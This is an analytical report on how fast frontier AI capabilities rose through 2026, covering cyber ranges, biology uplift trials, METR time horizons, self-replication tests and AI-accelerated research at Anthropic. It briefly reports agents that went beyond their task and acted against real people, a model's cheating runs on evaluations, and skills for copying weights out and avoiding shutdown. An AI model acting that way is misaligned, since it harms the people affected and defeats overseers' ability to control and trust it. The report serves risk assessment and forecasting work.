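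AISI's publication dates are a poor guide to when a skill first appeared. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident, reported in August, in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. It resumed most testing around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Customers had been using GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, for about three months by the time the public learned what it could do on Zero Energy. The delay was much shorter for GPT-6.2 Astra because AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November.

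### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the tests because AISI wanted to know what the models can do. The results therefore do not show what the public could get from the released versions, which are meant to refuse such work.

The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched for intruders, and no person or AI system responded to the attack, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, made the same point in the agency's companion post. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as writing that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Diario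 TI, he expects such attacks to be detectable, which helps only if the defenders react in time.

AISI also misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models reach the company's internal systems from the start without first breaking into its outward-facing ones, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this position "assumed compromise". The results are therefore little evidence of whether the models can break into a network from outside, which a real attacker would usually have to do first. The next version of the range will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

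The simulated network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, without the cloud services that most organisations now rely on for logins and security. It also had no real users. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was only to gain control of one part of the network, which is different from stealing particular data or shutting down a factory.

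But some differences from real life made the test harder. The models had no internet access. The network had none of the forgotten old machines that give intruders an easy way into many companies, and the NCSC noted that it may be more secure than many live networks. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

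The misconfiguration and the missing defenders weaken conclusions about how dangerous the Astra models are. They matter less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. That older model still failed, even though the misconfiguration was in the range itself and so probably gave it the same advantage.

### A step change, or an old trend seen through saturated tests

In the NCSC post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh advises organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. OpenAI puts a boundary in the same place, rating GPT-5.6 Sol High and the two Astra models Critical.

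The case for a continuing trend starts with the claim that existing benchmarks have become too easy to measure further progress. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said its AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". The article also reports a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models now saturate tests in months that were meant to last for years. Slater sells this kind of testing, so he has a reason to call the free alternatives useless, and he did not claim that progress has been steady. But if he is right about the benchmarks, they stopped measuring progress before 2026. A harder test introduced later would show all the unmeasured improvement at once, making a steady rise look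 like a jump.

GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws that OpenAI describes as saturated. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, the model scores 39.0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures by the software company noze. The model still has room to improve, since it fails on more than half of the recent cases. Some of the difference between the two scores may be because older flaws appeared in its training data.

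The first completion of The Last Ones fits the old trend well. Under the simplifying assumption that the attack's steps are independent, the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was about 0.4 of a doubling, or two months of progress at AISI's February rate. The two models came out about two months apart. The close match is partly luck, because with only ten attempts the improvement could be anywhere from zero to about nine months of progress. Still, the first completion of a full network attack by an AI is not by itself evidence of acceleration, since a model on the old trend would have done it at about that time.

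The Zero Energy result is harder to explain as a saturated test hiding an earlier rise, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both took the test and it was far too hard for Sol. Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs suggest that its true success rate is at least 76%, with 95% confidence. If Sol would have succeeded in one of every ten runs had AISI kept trying, going from 10% to 76% would take about three doublings, or more than 14 months at the February rate. Even if Sol's true rate was one in four, the rise would take 11 months at that rate, whereas OpenAI released the two models about two months apart.

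That calculation assumes the steps are about equally hard, which may be far from true of Zero Energy. With no planted way in, the attack could depend on one or two difficult discoveries. Two models with similar general skill could then score 0% and 100%, if one fell just short of the level needed for those discoveries and the other was just above it. The range also has only three published results, all from one developer's models, so they show scores before and after the rise but not how steep it was.

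Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber skills, compared the same two models on narrow tasks and on longer scenarios. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on narrow tasks rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. The table above shows how much gains of this size matter in a long attack. A model that succeeds at 85% of steps would complete 32 steps in a row less than 1% of the time, so removing most of the remaining failures could account for the whole change on Zero Energy. Because the scores reached 100%, they can't show whether removing those failures took an unusually large advance.

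Irregular also found little difference in evading detection, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, so it would not have exposed this weakness. The skills needed to get through an undefended network have risen fastest, and there is much less evidence that models have improved at staying hidden when a network is defended.

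The change was not yet obvious in real attacks in late 2026. In November, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he said the rise could come because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Software makers were already finding and fixing far more flaws than before, and the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploit.

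Cyber skills probably rose faster in 2026 than the 4.7-month trend. Two developers' models beat that trend on AISI's short tasks, and the Zero Energy results are hard to fit to it unless the range depends on very few hard steps. How much faster is unknown, because the short tasks are saturated and the hard range has too few results. For estimating warning time in cyber, 4.7 months is therefore better used as the slow case than as the central one. If the true doubling time is 3 months, a model at one-sixteenth of the dangerous horizon reaches it in 12 months instead of 19, before any allowance for under-elicitation or late detection.

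## How fast biology and chemistry skills have risen

Testers can watch a model carry out most of a cyber attack on a simulated network. Biology has no test as realistic, because making a biological weapon means growing and handling living material, and no responsible tester would let people practise that. Testers rely on written questions, tasks that a model can do on a computer, and trials in which people do safer laboratory work with or without a model's help. A model can answer the written questions in hours, so those scores go back to 2022, and they quickly rose past expert level. Laboratory trials are slow and rare, and the only large one, which used models from mid-2025, found that a model's help made little difference.

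### Written tests

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed the best-known written test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting experiments, which people usually learn in the lab rather than from textbooks. Many include images, and none contains explicitly hazardous material. In the paper that introduced the test, Götting and colleagues (2025) found that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025.

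By September 2026 the leading models scored nearly 60%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 58% for that model, 59% for Claude Mythos 5 from June and 55% for Claude Opus 5 from July. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts the latest models at 55% to 61%, about the same as teams of top human virologists.

The differences among those three Anthropic models are too small to rank them. Anthropic recently updated its test software, and on the old version Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, which reverses their order. Changing the software therefore moved a model's score about as much as a new release did. Reports also differ in which questions they use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) counts 279 questions in the full test and uses only the 107 that need no images, so its results are not comparable with Anthropic's.

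*LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) is the best source for a longer series on the same questions. It compared 27 models on eight biology benchmarks. Between November 2022 and April 2025, the best score on the text-only part of the VCT grew more than fourfold. Growth like that can't continue, because a model that already answers 44% of questions correctly can at most multiply its score by 2.3. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models released over 41 months on four-option questions about hazardous chemistry and biology. Knowledge rose within all four model families.

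AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a biology set and a chemistry set, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. AISI wrote the questions itself and has kept them private, which makes it less likely that models saw them in training. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022, models scored about 40% below these experts in biology, or about 23% of the available marks. By 2025, the best models scored 60% above the experts, or about 61% of the marks. Models did less well relative to the experts in chemistry but were catching up quickly.

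AISI's results also show that models passed experts on one written skill after another in about 18 months. Models first beat the experts on biology questions at the start of 2024 and on troubleshooting in the middle of that year. In late 2024 they began to write feasible laboratory protocols, some of which AISI confirmed in a real laboratory. By mid-2025 they beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs, a task on which their advice had until very recently been far worse than a PhD student's.

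### What novices gain at a desk

VCT scores measure how well a model answers questions written by experts. A novice using a model has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In a study by Scale AI's research division, novices who took the VCT with the help of models averaged 28%, according to Hindustan Times, which is above the experts' average but only about half of what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap may be due to the study's use of older models.

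Compared with the internet alone, though, models help novices a great deal with written and computer-based work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them across eight sets of such tasks. When AISI had non-experts write protocols for a virology experiment, the odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The probability rises by less than the odds, so if 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, about 34% of the model group would have.

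Older studies found much smaller gains from using a model. With GPT-4, OpenAI saw at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain in accuracy among 100 participants who worked on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without a model. Models have improved greatly since then, but the newer studies also used different tasks, so we can't calculate how fast capabilities rose by comparing the results.

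Models can also do some of the computer-based work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that require both biology and software skills: writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments, and getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequence. This is a small demonstration, but robots might eventually take over some of the hands-on lab work that novices find hard.

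Anthropic is sceptical of a similar screening test that it has used for several model generations, and plans to drop it. It says the automatic grader can pass designs that would not work in reality and reject some that might. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Beating the median expert on a computer task may therefore be weaker evidence of practical skill than it appears, at least until someone tests the designs in a laboratory.

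### The trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with lab work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and every frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

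Participants in both groups worked alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols, and did not tell them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 who could use models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who could use only the internet (6.6%).

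The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The group with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models completed the step.

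Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean about a quarter fewer successes, to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had made the planned one uninformative, so it deserves less weight than one specified in advance.

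### Why the trial neither shows an effect nor rules one out

So few people finished the core tasks that two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. The organisers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% needs about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site recruited for each of its groups.

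As on a cyber range, a modest gain at each stage could still matter a lot. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that the chances of success on the three tasks multiply. If a novice has a 40% chance on each task, the chance of completing all three is 6.4%, close to what the trial found. If a model raises each chance by a factor of 1.4, to 56%, the chance of completing all three rises to 17.6%, nearly three times as high.

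The tasks are not independent, since someone good at one is probably good at the others. Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of only 1.3 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a huge advantage over eight weeks, but its results are consistent with both no advantage and one large enough to worry about.

The conditions also differed from those of a real attempt. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks, which made success easier. But participants could not study outside the sessions and had only eight weeks, while a determined person could take much longer.

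How long the result stays relevant depends partly on what went wrong for the people with models. One explanation is that bench skills are hard to learn from text. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If this is the main obstacle, smarter models may not help novices much unless they also get better at demonstrating techniques or directing robots.

The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. On the DNA assembly task, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and found frequent incorrect advice, according to a notice in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could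 fix this within a generation or two. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the second is a good reason not to assume that the 2025 result holds for the models of late 2026.

Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. In the cell task, people who used the models more did no better. AISI, by contrast, reports that novices in its internal laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model, but it has published few details.

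### Developers' own trials, and the verdicts CB-1 and CB-2

Developers also compare how well people do with and without their models, usually at writing plans. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* listed such a trial at only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Anthropic's contractors worked in groups of 8 to 10 and had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

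This trial was part of the testing of Claude Opus 4. In the model's *System card* (May 2025), Anthropic concluded it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's safety level 3 for biological weapons. It released the model with the safeguards for that level.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds with more specific definitions. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

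Later trials used more qualified people. In late 2025, Anthropic had biologists with PhDs work on a virus-reconstruction task on paper, and those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In an April 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, the average scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of 1.7.

The drop from 1.97 to 1.7 doesn't mean the newer model was less helpful, because the trials differed and the highest possible factor depends on how well people do unaided. If they score 0.37 out of 1 with only the internet, no model can raise their score by more than a factor of 2.7. The summary *CB Threat Models* reports on a separate exercise for Mythos Preview, which covered catastrophic scenarios. No participant produced a plan that graders judged both credible to carry out and greatly improved by the model's help. Anthropic concluded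 that the model had not reached CB-2.

Two months later, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was also below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it relied heavily on experts who tried to plan attacks with the model and then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or web search) to 4 (insights of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. In chemistry, two experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

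Anthropic also paired five PhD biologists with people skilled in using models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, yet the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. The best team without a specialist outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is some evidence that a model can replace part of an expert's knowledge, though the specialists noticed technical problems that the model had missed. All the teams had the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without it, but their opinions are a weak substitute for a control group.

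Anthropic concluded, though with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. It cited the model's lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Its reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. The novices in 2025 had a similar problem.

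Anthropic treats its recent models as if they had reached the CB-1 threshold as a precaution, but it does not claim to have shown that a novice could succeed with their help. The date of such a decision therefore marks when the company could no longer make a convincing case that the model was safe without extra protection. The dangerous capability itself could arrive later or never. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models could give a novice this kind of help.

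### Why biology has no doubling time

Time horizons can't be calculated for most biology questions because they aren't tasks of known length. The nearest substitute is the log-odds of a correct answer, which the cyber section used for apprentice-level tasks. VCT scores rose from 43.8% for o3 to 59% for Mythos 5 in 14 months, an increase of 0.6 in log-odds. On AISI's biology questions, the log-odds rose by about 1.7 in roughly three years. Both rates are a little over 0.5 a year, about half the rate on the apprentice-level cyber tasks.

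This does not show that biology skills are rising half as fast. Converting log-odds into a horizon requires β, the slope at which success falls as tasks get longer, and nobody has measured it for models doing biology. Models are also nearing the maximum score on some of the tests. On AISI's troubleshooting questions, experts scored about 44% in biology, and by late 2025 the best models were almost 90% above the expert level. That would put them above 80%, where further progress hardly shows. And if lack of knowledge no longer holds novices back, the rate at which models' knowledge grows may be a poor measure of danger.

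Laboratory trials measure the danger more directly, but estimating how fast it is rising requires at least two trials with similar tasks and different generations of models. So far there has been one large trial, and the hands-on studies before it had ten or fewer participants. *BioTIER* (2026) describes uplift studies as "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained".

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and considers staff a bigger obstacle than money. Four people had to work on it for more than a year, whereas developers often have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session, so the trial mostly measured older models.

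The table shows how old the models in several studies were when the results came out. For studies with more than one model, it uses a model that was available from the start.

| Study | Model | Model released | Results published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's study of threat planning | GPT-4 | March 2023 | January 2024 | 10 months |
| Anthropic's weapon-acquisition plans | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | May 2025 | None |
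| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | February 2026 | 9 months |
| Liu and colleagues' robot experiments | o4-mini-high | April 2025 | June 2026 | 14 months |

A developer can finish a two-day planning exercise before it releases the model, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory results came out after several newer models had been released. They held their last session on 22 August 2025 and published on 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

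METR's author proposes a laboratory trial about every six months. That would help, but Hong and colleagues published their results nearly eight months after their first session. With the same delay, the latest published result would describe models that were current about 8 to 14 months earlier.

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have reported results by December 2026. By then, the best physical evidence was more than 15 months old, long enough for the cyber horizon to double three times at AISI's February rate. Models' usefulness in the laboratory could have grown half as fast without any reported trial showing it.

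Without a rate, we can only compare dates. Models surpassed experts on AISI's biology questions at the start of 2024, and in May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help to people with basic training. A developer that treated the AISI result as its first warning had about 16 months before it needed precautionary safeguards. Thirteen months after the Opus 4 finding, Anthropic already found it hard to say whether Mythos 5 could replace a leading weapons expert.

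## How fast the skills for long autonomous work and AI research have risen

The rate of improvement in long autonomous work can be estimated because METR's time horizons go back to models from 2019, whereas biology has many test scores but no such rate. The main difficulties are that the tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models, and that success on tidy test tasks may be weak evidence of the ability to do real research.

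### From four minutes to the end of the scale

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for some of the leading models. The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 estimates, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is as reported by Lee. In the last row, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs count as failures.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
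| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in slightly under three years. The rows for 2025 may be a little high, because in March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, well under half a doubling. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon at the limit of what the suite can measure.

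The doubling time is shorter when measured from a more recent starting point. In January, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows between three- and fourfold in a year at the slowest of these rates, and about 17-fold at the fastest.

The choice of tasks affects these rates. On METR's older suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time to 131 days. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, in which the doubling time changed by less than 10%, tested the effect of errors in the human times, not the effect of changing the tasks. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and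 used estimates for the rest.

The rise from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 took six months, which implies a doubling time of about 3.4 months. But the doubling time is about a year if the true value for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its interval, and about six weeks if it is at the top.

METR's new task set, TH2, is meant to fix this. It came out with the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is longer than January's 89 days and close to the 4.2 months that AISI had calculated from METR's data at 80% success. The very short January figure was therefore probably due in part to which models and tasks METR happened to have available. Doubling every 3.6 months is still fast, since it makes the horizon ten times as long in a year.

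### Work that a program cannot score

A program can check the answers to nearly all the tasks used to measure these horizons. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the horizons may reflect progress in the skills that are easiest to train. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify.

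METR's November update includes tests of work that requires judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both skills matter in AI research, where researchers have to decide which question is worth a month of work before they have any results. Feedback on such decisions is slow, which also makes the skill of making them hard to train.

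These results are good evidence that models still lack something that experienced researchers have, but they are much less informative about how fast the gap is closing. A count of useful designs, like a count of completed cyber ranges, can stay at zero through several generations of steady improvement. The judges were also specialists in this work, so they may have applied a high standard. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and that much more work is needed.

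### Skills for self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself to other computers and keep running would be much harder to shut down. AISI tests the skills needed for this separately. Its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, covers four areas: getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing the copy on new machines, and keeping it running for long periods.

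AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% two years later. That is a rise of at least 3.3 in log-odds, compared with 2.3 for the apprentice-level cyber tasks over about the same period. If the slope from METR's tasks applies here, the rise would correspond to a doubling in task length about every 4 months. This figure is very rough, since nobody has published human completion times for all the tasks, but it is similar to the rates for software and cyber.

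AISI ran these tests in controlled settings and cautions that success in them does not show that a model could replicate itself in real conditions. A real cloud company may check a new customer's identity or close a suspicious account. A model would also have to succeed in all four areas in the same attempt. If it had a 60% chance in each area, and those chances were independent, it would succeed in all four only 13% of the time. As with cyber ranges, that figure could rise quickly, since a 90% chance in each area would bring it to 66%.

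### Why AI research skill matters most for pace

Better AI research skills help developers build the next model sooner, while better hacking skills make a model more dangerous but don't by themselves speed up development. If AI systems help a developer improve its models twice as fast, the doubling times for cyber skills, long autonomous work and perhaps the written parts of biology can halve. A warning time calculated from past models would then be too long for all of them.

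The speed-up for a whole company is much smaller than for the tasks that AI helps with most. If a share s of the work goes k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

**S = 1 / [(1 − s) + s / k]**

If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about twice as fast, because the other 45% takes as long as before. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only about 2.2 times as fast. The models' weakness in judgement matters so much because, as long as people have to choose the directions and check the results, their time limits the pace. When models take over some of that work too, the possible speedup grows.

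The worry is that a better model speeds up research, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up further, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives an example in which the first two years' worth of progress takes one year, and the next three take six months, three months and six weeks. Eight years of progress would then take 22.5 months, and the total would stay under 24 months however many rounds followed. For this to happen, each generation would have to speed up research by more than enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find, and computing power and data would have to remain sufficient. The process may never start, or it may stop after a round or two.

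The acceleration can also start well before AI does the research alone. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026), in a review published that May, agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that the model could not do research in key fields on its own, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic's staff survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not account for a substantial speed-up before full automation. Six months later, METR reported such a speed-up at Anthropic.

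### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the team had four people. They saw unreleased models' test scores, internal surveys, and data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and computing power. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. METR published its results on 5 November.

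METR concluded that as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The blog thezvi quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models affect this result. The blog says that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos.

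METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR thought they could not explain why it had lasted. The timing fits AI assistance, because the acceleration began around when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. One researcher, quoted by 80,000 Hours, said that promising directions had come up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

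In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Employees answered with little thought, and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, as the formula above shows.

METR looked for shortages of computing power, data or ideas that would stop further gains over the next 12 months and found none. It has little confidence in that finding, because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic shared more information.

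### How much weight the twofold figure can bear

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the work. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also needs Anthropic's cooperation to get this kind of access, and critics see that as a reason to doubt that METR can act as a check on the company.

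The philosopher Toby Ord reads the public scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Without that jump, 80,000 Hours reports, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may well be true, but Anthropic redacted the main reasons, so outsiders can't use them to choose between 1.4 and 2.

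Anthropic's progress also looks less exceptional compared with its competitors' progress than with its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, since Anthropic could have increased other inputs. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, however, checked public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result and ended up convinced by it.

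A German translation of METR's summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists possible errors in both directions. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive, and the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated growth in what models achieve in the real world.

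Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2" and concluded that it had not crossed its threshold of two years of progress in one year. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more and still reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

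The two positions differ less than they seem to. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. But Anthropic's policy requires only that research automation be a plausible cause of two years' progress in one year. METR's result arguably meets that condition, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it did. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed this threshold, judging by the current pace of progress and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications.

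The speed-up is probably real, since METR, Anthropic and at least one sceptic using public data all found one. Its size is much less certain, and the public evidence alone fits a 1.4-fold speed-up about as well as a twofold one. Scores began to rise faster around October 2025, but outsiders didn't get METR's estimate until 13 months later. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because it takes results from several models to show that a trend has become steeper.

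### Much shorter horizons in real research

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmark trends overstate what AI can do in real research. Using data published by OpenAI and Google, he finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. The 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

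OpenAI's own post allows a partial check. From March to October, OpenAI estimates, its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. If the midpoints of the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours (halfway on a logarithmic scale), the logistic curve passes through both points in each month with these horizons:

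| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
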